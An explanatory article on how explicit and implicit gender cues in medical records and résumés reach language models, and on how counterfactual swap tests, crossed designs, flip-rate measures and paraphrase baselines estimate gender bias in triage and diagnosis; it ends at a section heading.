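# Explicit and implicit gender cues in text given to language models

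## What counts as a gender cue, and how it reaches the model

Hospitals are piloting large language models to help rank emergency patients by urgency, and recruiters use them to grade résumés. The model receives only text about the patient or applicant, so it can infer the person's sex only from the words in that text. A gender cue is any part of the input from which a human or a model could infer whether someone is a woman or a man. Some cues state the person's sex outright, while others only suggest it. Research on gender bias in language models often depends on which of these cues a model responds to.

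An invented emergency record contains the main kinds:

> Name: Claire Morel. Sex: F. Age: 58. Heart rate: 104. Blood pressure: 148/92. Complaint: chest pain. Note: Patient brought in by her husband. She has had tightness in the chest since this morning; it came on while cooking for the grandchildren. Tearful, very anxious. He reports a similar episode last month.

The entry "Sex: F" is the *sex field*, a structured slot in the hospital's database. "She" and "her" are *textual markers*, words in running prose that give the patient's gender by their grammar or meaning. "Woman", "Mrs" and "his wife" are also textual markers. "Claire" is a *name cue*, which indicates gender only because most people called Claire are women. The rest is *indirect wording*. The patient was cooking for grandchildren, and the nurse wrote "tearful" and "very anxious". These details could describe a man, but a reader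 with no other cues would probably guess a woman.

Indirect wording is hard to handle because it can also be part of the substance of the record. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of five language models on emergency cases, cite a review which found that clinicians more often attribute women's pain to psychological causes. If so, "very anxious" may appear in the note partly because the patient is a woman. Deleting the phrase would remove a gender cue, a trace of someone's earlier judgement and possibly a real symptom. Recommendation letters also contain indirect cues. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, examined 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme and found that "emotional" and "humanitarian" were typical of letters about women.

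### From record to prompt

A hospital keeps a patient's sex, age and heart rate in a table and the nurse's note as free text. An older statistical model would take the table as numbers, with a coefficient for sex, and an analyst could inspect that coefficient or drop the variable. A language model has no separate variable for sex. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so someone must first write the table out as text.

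Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, did this for emergency visits to Bordeaux University Hospital. They joined all the entries and notes for a visit into a single string, each value beside the name of its variable, and trained language models to reproduce the urgency score that the nurse had given. The prompt holds this string and an instruction to reply with a score and nothing else. The model's answer is the score whose token it rates most probable given the whole prompt:

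ŷ = arg max p(t_y | x), taken over the possible scores y

Here x is the prompt and t_y is the token that stands for score y. Sex enters the formula only through x, which includes the "F" after "Sex:" and the "She" in the note. Either cue can shift the probabilities.

Young and Matthews went further in converting the table into ordinary text. Their template opens with a line that combines name, age and gender, such as "Keisha, 59-year-old female", and then gives the complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The gender came from a database column, but the model receives it as an ordinary noun in a phrase. The distinction between "field" and "text" therefore describes where the data came from, since the model processes both as tokens.

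The sex field and pronouns are still not interchangeable. The field appears once, in a fixed place that is usually early and next to a label. Pronouns can appear anywhere in the text, and a long note may repeat the patient's gender in every sentence. If an experimenter changes "Sex: F" to "Sex: M" in the record above but leaves the note alone, the patient is male in the first line and "she" in the sixth.

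The cues differ most in how they can be removed. In the Bordeaux data, the sex entry is either 0 or 1, and one subtraction flips it. To rewrite the notes, Guerra-Adames and colleagues needed a second language model, which they gave hand-made examples of correctly rewritten records. Alexander and colleagues instead merged two public lists of gendered terms and wrote search patterns to catch forms such as "she's" and "mothers!". They replaced every male term with its female counterpart because a neutral "they" could have broken the grammar. However, no agreed list exists for indirect wording, and a list doesn't identify whom a word refers to. In the invented record, "he" is the husband, so a script that swaps every pronoun will change his sex along with the patient's. Structured entries can have a similar problem. The Bordeaux data recorded the gender of both the triage nurse and the patient,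 and in a string that includes both, only the variable names distinguish them.

Names raise a different difficulty because research records often lack them. The American emergency database behind Young and Matthews' cases omits patient names for privacy reasons, so they added the name cue themselves, drawing each first name from a pool that matched the patient's recorded gender and race. Matching on race matters because a first name can signal both gender and race, and a careless swap would change both.

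The number of gender cues also depends on the language. English marks gender mainly in pronouns and a limited set of nouns. French also marks it by agreement, on determiners, adjectives and participles. A French nurse might write "Patiente tombée à domicile, confuse, fatiguée, adressée par son médecin" (patient fell at home, confused, tired, referred by her doctor). Five of the French words have feminine forms. The English version marks gender only in "her", whereas the French "son" doesn't show the patient's gender because it agrees with "médecin". To turn the French patient into a man, an editor must change all five words, and missing one ending leaves the record ungrammatical and contradictory. Guerra-Adames and colleagues therefore included agreement endings in their worked examples and told the rewriting model not to correct spelling mistakes, so that the two versions would differ only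 in gender. Gendered words can also come from outside the record. Their French instruction for scoring uses the masculine "pour le patient" regardless of the patient's gender.

### The conflict over "explicit" and "implicit"

Most papers sort these cues into explicit and implicit ones, but not in the same way. Guerra-Adames and colleagues call the table entry explicit and the gendered words in the notes implicit. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models identical résumés under different names. One experiment used popular male and female first names, which they describe as testing gender implicitly. The other added "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" to gender-neutral names, which they describe as testing it explicitly. Alexander and colleagues count names, pronouns, titles and family terms as explicit and keep "implicit" for adjectives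 and other vocabulary that suggests gender.

| Cue | Guerra-Adames and colleagues | Gerszberg and colleagues | Alexander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex field | explicit | not tested | absent from the letters |
| Pronouns | implicit | explicit | explicit |
| Titles and family terms | implicit | not tested | explicit |
| First names | not part of the swap | implicit | explicit |
| Adjectives and topics | left unchanged | left unchanged | implicit |

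Each column divides cues on a different principle. The Bordeaux division depends on where the cue appears, with explicit cues in the table and implicit ones in the prose. The résumé division depends on whether the reader has to infer the gender, so a pronoun is explicit and a name is implicit. The division in the letters depends roughly on whether a word list can catch the cue. Each is reasonable for its experiment, but the word "she" is implicit in a Bordeaux triage note and explicit on a résumé. A claim such as "implicit cues matter more than explicit ones" therefore has no fixed meaning across this literature, and two papers that seem to disagree about it may have measured different things. Usage can vary even within a single paper. Guerra-Adames and colleagues say the step that rewrites the notes edits "explicit and implicit gendered mentions", but their examples are pronouns, gendered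 nouns, family terms and honorifics, all of which their results later count as implicit.

Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the cue. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Batista and Chintalapudi, 2026), another résumé experiment, contrasts an "identity header", made up of name, honorific and pronouns, with "gender-coded descriptors" in the body of the résumé. These labels let a reader see what changed, but because the header changes as a block, the results can't show whether an effect came from the name or the pronouns.

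### Cue and bias

"Implicit" has a second use, which causes more confusion than the first. In psychology, an implicit bias is an association that affects people's judgement without their intending it, and often without their noticing. The word then describes how someone judges, whereas in "implicit cue" it describes the input. Either can occur without the other. A nurse may read "Sex: F", an explicit cue, and rate the patient less urgent without meaning to. A recruiter who wants no women on the team may search anonymised résumés for the name of a women's college, which is a deliberate bias that relies on an implicit cue.

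Both senses of "implicit" can occur in one paper. Gerszberg and colleagues test gender "implicitly" through names, and later wonder whether their questions failed to reach the models' "deeper, implicit biases". Guerra-Adames and colleagues discuss implicit cues in the notes, as well as implicit bias among clinicians as a possible source of the disparities they study. They caution that their results are not evidence of conscious bias, nor direct proof of how clinicians behave at the bedside. An experiment that changes a cue and records the answer can show that the answer depends on the cue, but not whether anything like an unconscious association is the reason.

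A text can contain a gender cue that doesn't affect how readers judge it. Alexander and colleagues trained classifiers to guess applicants' gender from letters without the obvious markers. If a classifier can do this, the letters must still contain information about gender, but we don't yet know whether a committee or a model would score the applicants differently because of it.

### Sex, gender and the triage scale

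Guerra-Adames and colleagues follow the usual distinction, in which sex refers to biological and physiological characteristics and gender to socially constructed ones, but the data seldom separate the two. Their table holds the patient's administrative sex, the American database has a column called "gender" with the same two values, and the residency applicants reported their own gender as male or female. Only Gerszberg and colleagues include a third category, through "they/them", and they suspect that the models may not have fully understood those pronouns on a résumé. Swapping the label in a patient's record does not separate sex from gender either. It leaves heart rate, symptoms and history unchanged, so the resulting "man" has a particular woman's presentation. The output does not show whether the model treats the label as a fact about a body or about a social role.

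For a résumé this hardly matters, since the applicant's sex is irrelevant to most jobs. In medicine the patient's sex is often relevant, and seeing where requires knowing how emergency patients are scored. Triage sorts arriving patients by how soon they need care. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the standard American scale, which has five levels, from 1 for the most urgent to 5 for the least. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention and then whether the presentation is high-risk. For stable patients, the level also depends on the resources the nurse expects them to need before they can be admitted, discharged or transferred. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the American one sets no waiting times.

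The part about resources complicates any comparison of women and men. If one version of a record gets a 3 and the other a 4, the model may have judged the second patient less ill or expected fewer tests. It could have learned to expect fewer tests for women from past practice. Young and Matthews cite a registry study of 598,911 heart-attack admissions in which women received less aggressive diagnostic work-ups than men.

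French hospitals also use five-level scales, numbered in the same direction. *FRENCH triage* (2018), published by the French society of emergency medicine (SFMU), splits level 3 into 3A and 3B. No scale is a perfect standard, and the Emergency Nurses Association reports 59 per cent accuracy in studies of how users assign levels. So when researchers speak of *undertriage*, a score less urgent than it should be, they mean less urgent than the nurse's recorded score or the matched record's score, neither of which has been verified as correct for the patient.

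The French grid also shows when sex is legitimate information. It has separate entries for problems in early and late pregnancy, and it rates vaginal bleeding as more urgent if the patient is or may be pregnant, and scrotal pain as more urgent if the nurse suspects a twisted testicle. A model would be worse if it ignored sex in such cases, so experimenters remove them before making any swaps. Young and Matthews excluded 4,577 obstetric visits from their source data, then left 22 of their 9,368 cases unpaired because the complaint was tied to one sex. Guerra-Adames and colleagues dropped several categories of complaint and searched the notes for 33 French terms and word stems. They searched for "uter" anywhere inside a word, which finds mentions of the uterus but also "chuter" (to fall).

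These filters remove cases in which sex determines the answer and keep those in which it may only change the probabilities. Chest pain is the standard example. In a study that Young and Matthews cite, women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died there at more than twice the rate of men the same age. The gap narrowed with age and was no longer significant after 74. On that evidence, a younger woman with a suspected heart attack should be treated more urgently than a man her age, and a model's decision to give her less urgency is unjustified. A defender of the model could reply that a man her age with chest pain is more likely to be having a heart attack. Deciding between these arguments requires data on real patients' outcomes, which a pair of swapped records does not contain.

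## How tests separate the sex field from the text

A patient's sex can reach a triage score by three routes. The registration desk enters it in the sex field, and the nurse writes "she" or "he" in the note. Sex also affects the rest of the record. A woman's heart attack may come with different symptoms from a man's, and a nurse may put the same distress down as anxiety in a woman and as pain in a man. Vital signs, symptoms, history and indirect wording together make up the record's *documented content*. The causal picture is then:

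- sex → sex field → score
- sex → textual markers → score
- sex → documented content → score

An arrow means that a change on the left can produce a change on the right. A first name adds a fourth route, which works much like the markers. If a model gives women less urgent scores than men on average, we can't tell from the average which route is responsible, or even whether anything is wrong, since the women may have been less ill. Experimenters therefore change some cues in the records and keep the others the same.

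### What counterfactual fairness requires

Many of these experiments take their standard from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. On their definition, a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every score y and every other value a′ that A can take. A is the protected attribute, here sex, and X is everything else in the record. Ŷ is the predicted score. U stands for background factors that nobody observed and that sex does not cause. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the patient's sex to a′ and let everything that depends on sex change with it. Both sides of the equation condition on the same actual patient, so the comparison is between her and the man she would have been, and not between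 her and some other man.

Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps. As an invented example, suppose that nurses score women's pain one point lower on a 0-to-10 scale than they would score the same pain in a man, and that a woman's record gives her pain as 6. The first step uses the record to infer the background factor, her underlying pain, which is 7. The second step sets her sex to male. The third recomputes everything that depends on sex, so the counterfactual record has "Sex: M", "he" and a pain score of 7.

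A gender swap leaves out the third step. The experimenter changes the field and the markers but copies the documented content unchanged, which produces a man whose pain is 6. Suppose a model ignores the field and the markers and lowers the triage score by 0.2, towards greater urgency, for each point of recorded pain. It gives both versions the same score and passes the swap test. It is still unfair by Kusner and colleagues' definition, because the man this patient would have been gets a score 0.2 more urgent than hers. The swap cannot detect this bias because it is already in the pain entry.

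A model can also be counterfactually fair but fail the swap test. A second model adds the missing point back whenever the patient is a woman. It uses a pain score of 7 for both the patient and her true counterfactual, so it is counterfactually fair. But the swapped record describes a man with a pain score of 6, which the model leaves unchanged. Its scores for the original and swapped records differ by 0.2, so it fails the swap test.

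Kusner and colleagues prove the general point for a linear model of car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more likely than anyone else to have accidents. A price based on colour alone overcharges that group. A regression on both colour and race cancels the group's preference and is fair. Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs, known as *fairness through unawareness*, creates the unfairness here. Silva, a co-author of the original paper, complains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that later work confused unawareness with counterfactual fairness, though the two are close to opposites.

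What a swap does test is nearer to a variant in Kusner and colleagues' supplement, *path-dependent* counterfactual fairness. The analyst first decides which routes from the protected attribute to the outcome are unfair, then keeps the variables on the other routes at their actual values. Their example adapts the admissions dispute at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women applied more often to courses with high rejection rates. If we regard the choice of course as the applicant's own, we may hold it fixed and ask only whether sex made a further difference. Writing the model's answer as a function of field, markers and content, a gender swap on a woman's record similarly measures

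Ŷ(F, F, x) − Ŷ(M, M, x)

with the same content x in both terms. Holding x fixed is easy to defend for "tightness in the chest" and much harder for "very anxious".

Papers that use swaps often give the broader definition and test the narrower one. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) quotes the formula and explains the counterfactual as changing the attribute "while keeping all else the same". *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) instead interprets "other things being equal" as holding fixed only what the protected attribute does not affect, so the pain entry would have to change. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), applying the definition requires first choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. In a swap test, the closest world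 is the one whose text changes least.

That choice has a practical advantage because an experimenter can produce the swapped record, whereas the full counterfactual depends on a theory of what the nurse would have written about a man. Kusner and colleagues accept that no data can fully confirm such a theory. Silva describes two causal models that no experiment could distinguish, although the choice between them affects whether a predictor counts as fair.

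*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez et al., 2025), a follow-up to the Bordeaux study, therefore calls its swaps a sensitivity analysis and claims no causal effect in the technical sense. It acknowledges that sex may have shaped the documented content. But because the swaps hold that content fixed, a difference between two versions of one record cannot be explained by men arriving at hospital sicker than women on average.

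### Which cues to change

The designs differ in what they do to the field and to the markers. Applied to a woman's record, and leaving her name aside, they compare these versions:

| Design | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Swap everything | Sex: F, "she" | Sex: M, "he" |
| Swap the field only | Sex: F, "she" | Sex: M, "she" |
| Swap the markers only | Sex: F, "she" | Sex: F, "he" |
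| Delete the field, swap the markers | no field, "she" | no field, "he" |
| Delete the note, swap the field | Sex: F, no note | Sex: M, no note |
| Neutralise all cues | Sex: F, "she" | no field, "the patient" |

Swapping the sex field and all the stated gender cues in the text together measures their joint effect. Both versions of the record are consistent and could belong to a real patient, but the effect can't be divided between the field and the text.

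A language model that swaps the gender in a nurse's note may also make other changes, such as correcting typing errors, and these could cause a difference in scores. Rickman therefore had a model, Llama 3, first copy out every care record, which tidied the spelling, and then swap the gender in the copy. He discarded pairs whose versions differed in the number of sentences or in the number of words per sentence, not counting gendered words. He also removed records that would describe a different situation after a swap, such as those mentioning domestic violence. After these exclusions, 617 pairs remained.

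Changing only the sex field or only the gender markers in the text seems the obvious way to separate their effects. This measures the effect of the field while the markers still indicate a woman, or the effect of the markers while the field still indicates a woman. Young and Matthews did something similar with names. In one condition they changed the sex words and kept the name, which gave "Keisha, 59-year-old male". In another they changed only the name.

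The second condition replaced the name with another from the same gender and race, as when Keisha became Aaliyah. It therefore measures how much the model reacts to a different name, not how much it reacts to a man's name. In the full swap, Keisha becomes a man with a man's name. The two conditions together do not make up that change, so there is no reason to expect their effects to add up to the effect of the full swap.

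Guerra-Adames and colleagues avoided contradictory records by deleting one source of gender cues and swapping the other. Their "text-isolated" test removes the sex field and swaps the gendered words in the notes. Their "tabular-isolated" test removes the free text and swaps the field. Each test shows what one cue does when the other is missing. But while the text-isolated test removes only a single entry, the tabular-isolated test removes the history and the description of symptoms along with the pronouns. A model with so little clinical information may give more weight to whatever is left, including sex. It also learned its task on complete records, so it may handle a record without a note badly for reasons unrelated to gender.

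Deletion also needs a matched comparison, in which both versions lack the deleted channel, as in the table. Comparing the shortened, swapped record with the intact original would mix the effect of the swap with that of the deletion.

A neutral version, which doesn't state the patient's sex, gives a reference point for comparing the female and male versions. Suppose a model gives a mean score of 3.10 to the female versions of some records, 3.00 to the male versions and 3.01 to the neutral ones. Nearly all of the difference then comes from stating that the patient is a woman, and the model scores patients of unstated sex much like men. A swap between female and male alone would show only the 0.10 gap.

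Removing gender cues risks removing other relevant information. Young and Matthews' "blind" prompt drops the line that contains the patient's name, age and gender, so they added a version that keeps the age, which matters for triage. Neutralising both texts in a swapped pair also provides a check on the method, because complete editing makes the two texts identical. Any remaining difference in score must then come from randomness in the system.

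Neutralising records only at test time does not change what the model learned from gendered ones. Guerra-Adames and colleagues therefore also retrained a model on American emergency records after removing the sex field and neutralising the notes, then compared its average scores for female and male patients. This tests whether a model that never received the direct cues would still reproduce the gap through the documented content. It could, because the nurses who gave the training scores knew each patient's sex. As in the red car example, a model that is not given the protected attribute may rely more on whatever correlates with it.

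The retraining test compares different patients, so differences in illness affect the result. If the women were sicker than the men but their notes understated it, a retrained model might give both groups the same average prediction and still be unfair to the women. Silva proves that a predictor can satisfy *demographic parity*, meaning its scores are statistically independent of the protected attribute, and still fail counterfactual fairness. Retraining also changes the whole model, not just one input. Guerra-Adames and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, which would have shown how much the gap varies between runs.

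### Crossing the field with the markers

A two-by-two design makes all four combinations of field and markers from each record. Suppose a model gives the following mean scores, where a higher number means less urgent:

| | Female markers | Male markers |
|---|---|---|
| **Female field** | 3.10 | 3.06 |
| **Male field** | 3.05 | 3.00 |

Write FM for a female field with male markers, and so on, with the field first. The field then has two effects, depending on the markers around it:

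- With female markers: FF − MF = 3.10 − 3.05 = 0.05
- With male markers: FM − MM = 3.06 − 3.00 = 0.06

So do the markers:

- With a female field: FF − FM = 3.10 − 3.06 = 0.04
- With a male field: MF − MM = 3.05 − 3.00 = 0.05

The joint effect is FF − MM = 0.10. The *interaction* is the difference between the two field effects, 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. The difference between the two marker effects is also −0.01. The interaction is negative because each cue adds a little less when the other already indicates a woman.

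Swapping one channel at a time in women's records gives effects of 0.05 and 0.04, which sum to 0.09. Doing the same in men's records gives 0.06 and 0.05, which sum to 0.11. Neither sum equals the effect of swapping both channels together, even though both calculations are correct.

Changing the cues in sequence does recover the total. Starting from FF, changing the field first and the markers second gives 0.05 for each. Changing the markers first gives 0.04 for the markers and 0.06 for the field. Averaging over the two orders assigns (0.05 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.055 to the field and (0.05 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.045 to the markers, which sum to 0.10. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

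The division is a convention and doesn't answer every practical question. The table has no version without a sex field, so a hospital can't use it to learn what deleting the field would do.

The gap between the two shares is 0.055 − 0.045 = 0.01, which equals FM − MF. This holds for any numbers in the table, because the two consistent versions cancel out. A claim that the field matters more than the markers, or less, therefore depends only on which cue the model follows in the contradictory records.

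In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues used this design on 300 résumés. They crossed the identity header with the gender-coded descriptors to measure how much of the total difference each accounted for. For résumés with all four answers, the two effects sum exactly to the total, as they must when each is averaged over both settings of the other. The crossed résumés are also more natural than a mixed triage record, because "empathetic" is an unremarkable word in a man's résumé, while "she" in a patient record marked "Sex: M" looks like an error.

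### Why single-channel effects fail to add up

The interaction in the first example was small. It can be much larger if the model treats the cues as redundant or reacts to the contradiction between them. Two invented models show the extremes:

| Model | FF | FM | MF | MM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the patient as a woman if any cue is female | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Ignores gender but scores conflicting records as more urgent | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

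With the first model, changing one cue in a woman's record has no effect, because the other still identifies her as a woman. Changing both moves the score by 0.10, so an experimenter who changes only one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. In men's records, changing either cue alone has the full effect of 0.10, so the sum of the two effects is twice the true total. Testing each cue with the other deleted gives the same inflated sum if the model ignores missing cues. Real records are highly redundant, so a script that misses a single pronoun may not change the model's answer.

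The second model has no gender bias, but swapping only the sex field or only the text markers still makes its score more urgent by 0.10, whatever the patient's original sex. Something like this could happen in practice, because conflicting records are rare in ordinary data and a conflict may suggest a mixed-up file. The sign of this problem is that the score shifts in the same direction whether the edit turns women into men or men into women, whereas an effect of gender should reverse. In the full two-by-two design, the field effect is 0.10 with female markers and −0.10 with male markers, so the average is zero.

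In triage results for one of Young and Matthews' models, swapping the name and sex words together changed fewer answers than swapping either alone. However, the single swaps ran through a different provider, which may account for some of the difference.

### Counting changed answers

The simplest alternative to mean scores for summarising such experiments is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers. Guerra-Adames and colleagues call it the pairwise disagreement rate. It ignores the direction of the changes and misses shifts in probability that leave the answer the same. A triage model outputs its most probable score, so a cue can shift the probabilities in every record without causing any flips if the same score remains the most probable in each pair.

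Three other measures take direction into account:

- The *female-to-male ratio of unfavourable flips*, which Young and Matthews use, divides the number of pairs in which the female version gets the less urgent score by the number in which the male version does. A ratio of 1 means no preference.
- The *directional skew* applies to one direction of swap, such as men rewritten as women. It is the share of pairs whose score becomes less urgent minus the share whose score becomes more urgent.
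- The *pooled per-pair rate* combines both directions. Guerra-Adames and colleagues give each pair a value e_i of +1 if the female version is less urgent, −1 if it is more urgent and 0 if the two are equal. The rate is the average, (1/N) Σ e_i, over all N pairs.

Suppose three models each score 1,000 pairs, half made from women's records and half from men's:

| Model | Female version less urgent | Male version less urgent | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio | Pooled rate |
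|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 12% | 1.0 | 0% |
| B | 66 | 54 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| C | 16 | 4 | 2% | 4.0 | 1.2% |

Model A changes its answer for 120 patients and favours neither sex. Model C changes only 20 answers but has the same directional effect as model B. Model C's ratio is much higher than model B's because the ratio excludes pairs that didn't flip, and with so few flips, a handful of cases could change it greatly. Readers can convert between papers that report different measures by calculating the pooled rate as f × (R − 1) / (R + 1), where f is the flip rate and R is the ratio.

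The skews show why an experiment should swap the sex in both directions. Suppose model B rates 33 of 500 men's records as less urgent and 27 as more urgent when they are rewritten as women's. The skew is +1.2 per cent. When 500 women's records are rewritten as men's, it rates 27 as less urgent and 33 as more urgent, so the skew is −1.2 per cent. Both skews describe the same disadvantage for the female version. Adding their sizes to get 2.4 per cent would count it twice, so Guerra-Adames and colleagues average over pairs instead.

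Model A could have a skew of +1.2 per cent in both directions, with 33 scores less urgent and 27 more urgent each time. An experimenter who only changed men's records into women's would get identical figures from A and B. With model A, the rewriting itself has made records look less urgent, whatever the patient's new sex. The pooled rate cancels this effect completely only if the originals include equal numbers of men's and women's records. If there are more men's records, part of the effect remains and looks like an effect of gender.

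Flips can be harmful even when the pooled rate is zero. Kusner and colleagues warn that an average effect can conceal strong discrimination against half of a population and in favour of the other half. Model A might rate chest pain as less urgent in women and abdominal pain as less urgent in men, and the two effects would cancel out. But its 120 flips might equally be arbitrary reactions to any change of wording, so a flip rate needs to be compared with a paraphrase baseline. A fixed threshold can't distinguish systematic bias from arbitrary reactions. Young and Matthews set thresholds in advance, attributing a flip rate below 5 per cent to chance and treating one above 15 per cent as a sign of systematic bias. Model C's flip rate is well below 5 per cent, yet four in five of its flips go against women.

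## Does a gender swap change more than a paraphrase does?

Young and Matthews' upper threshold, a flip rate of 15 per cent, makes sense only if harmless edits change far fewer answers than that. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions. They left out questions in which the patient's gender mattered clinically and swapped every gendered word in the rest. The swap changed 14.9 per cent of the answers given by a small, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When another model instead reworded one sentence in each original question, altering about as many tokens as the swap had, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.1 per cent of its answers.

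The gender swap changed about 137 answers, and the paraphrase changed about 130. The paraphrase result suggests that the model changes about one answer in seven after almost any small edit. Without it, a reader would probably conclude from the gender-swap result that the model diagnoses men and women differently.

### A swap changes more than gender

In epidemiology, a *compound treatment* is an intervention that makes several changes at once, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Yang and colleagues argue that every gender swap is a compound treatment. Replacing "woman" with "man" changes the patient's gender, but it also puts a different token into the prompt, and the two tokens differ in how often they appeared in the training data and which words they usually appeared beside. The model may react to any of these differences.

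A text can also state the same gender in many ways, from "Sex: F" to "she". Researchers often assume that every version of a treatment has the same effect, an assumption called *treatment variation irrelevance*. If it fails, different wordings have different effects, so "the effect of the patient's gender on the score" has no single value. Separating the sex field from the textual markers only makes sense if the assumption might fail.

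One remedy is to try many wordings and show that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead average the effect over whatever wordings the swap produces, and test whether that average is larger than the effect of a paraphrase that keeps gender the same.

### How the comparison works

Yang and colleagues measure the size of a gender swap by counting the tokens it inserts, deletes or replaces and dividing by the length of the original. They then ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens. If the share is off by more than half a percentage point, the model generates another paraphrase, up to 50 times. In one post from a medical forum, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

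Larger paraphrases change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6 per cent of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home when Yang and colleagues reworded 5 per cent of the tokens in a set of patient cases, and 14 per cent when they reworded 60 per cent. This complicates comparisons between the field and the text, because swapping the field may change one token, while swapping the markers in a long note can change dozens. The text swap could then cause more flips even if gender had no effect on the model's answers, so each swap needs to be compared with a paraphrase of the same size.

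An easier control is to put the same irrelevant sentence before every case, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This cannot distort the description of a patient's symptoms, but the added sentence doesn't match the length of the edit being tested.

The next step is to measure how far each edit moves the model. Because flip rates miss shifts that leave the answer the same, Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities themselves. If P is the distribution over answers for the original text, Q the distribution for the edited text and M their average, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

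JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

with each sum taken over the possible answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if they have no answer in common. A change in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02. They also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which has no upper limit.

Each case now has two distances, one for the swap and one for the paraphrase. A paired t-test checks whether the first is larger on average:

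Δ_i = JSD(original_i, swapped_i) − JSD(original_i, paraphrased_i)

Pairing removes differences between cases, since some questions are so finely balanced that any edit moves the answer.

These distances have no sign, so they can't show whether the model favours men or women. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression on the log-odds of an answer, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

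y_i(swapped) − y_i(paraphrased) = β d_i + ε_i

Here d_i is +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. The coefficient β is the directional effect. As with the pooled rate, the sample should have equal numbers of men and women.

### The MedPerturb claim

The best-known result that Yang and colleagues re-examined comes from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). MedPerturb is a benchmark of 800 clinical texts. Its gender and style experiments start from 100 cases, half of them summaries of cancer patients with a question from the patient and half posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. A language model rewrote each case in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure, and adding "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". Four models and 36 medical students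 then answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other resource.

Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by the *mutual information* between the answers before and after a rewrite, which is high if one answer predicts the other. Mutual information was higher for the students than for the models under nearly every rewrite. They concluded that gender and style influence models more than human experts.

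Mutual information is a poor measure for this comparison because it also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a model tells 1 patient in 100 to manage at home, and none of its answers change after the rewrite. Its mutual information is only 0.06. A group of students who say yes to half the patients and change one answer in five scores 0.19. The MedPerturb models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended resources, so part of their apparent instability may come from the measure.

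Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and added the matched paraphrases. Four rewrites, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. They applied a Bonferroni correction within groups of 12 tests, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. Only 5 tests were significant, all of them for colorful language on the smaller model. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect for any question, model or measure. The gender rewrites also did not have a larger effect than the irrelevant sentence.

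The reanalysis addresses only part of the original claim. It gives no reason to think the two Llama models react more to gender than to other changes in wording, but it doesn't show that they are as consistent as people, since nobody gave the students paraphrases. It also leaves out GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

In a larger follow-up, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, repeated the claim with ten physicians and a different control. They kept only cases in which the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the rewrite. This makes it less likely that the rewrite changed the clinical picture, but it does not separate gender from wording. Their accuracy figures on whether the patient should be seen in person suggest that the distinction matters:

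| Rewrite | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 83.9% → 60.8% | 94.5% → 80.7% | 98.2% → 95.2% |
| Gender removed | 84.2% → 60.5% | 94.7% → 78.8% | 97.8% → 94.4% |
| Colorful tone | 82.6% → 61.2% | 93.4% → 77.7% | 94.9% → 86.8% |
| Uncertain tone | 83.0% → 61.2% | 93.0% → 73.1% | 96.0% → 86.6% |

DeepSeek loses between 21 and 24 points on all four rewrites, whether they change gender or tone. The tone rewrites cover fewer cases, but losses this similar suggest a cause that all four rewrites share, rather than the change in gender. GPT-4o loses about 3 points when the gender changes and 8 or 9 when the tone changes.

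The follow-up also splits the swap results by the patient's original gender. Most differences between women and men were not significant. The exception was MedGemma, a medical model, which was less accurate about in-person visits for women. It remained less accurate for the same patients after the swap changed their stated gender to male. If the stated gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it, so the gap probably comes from the content of the cases.

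### A gender effect that survives

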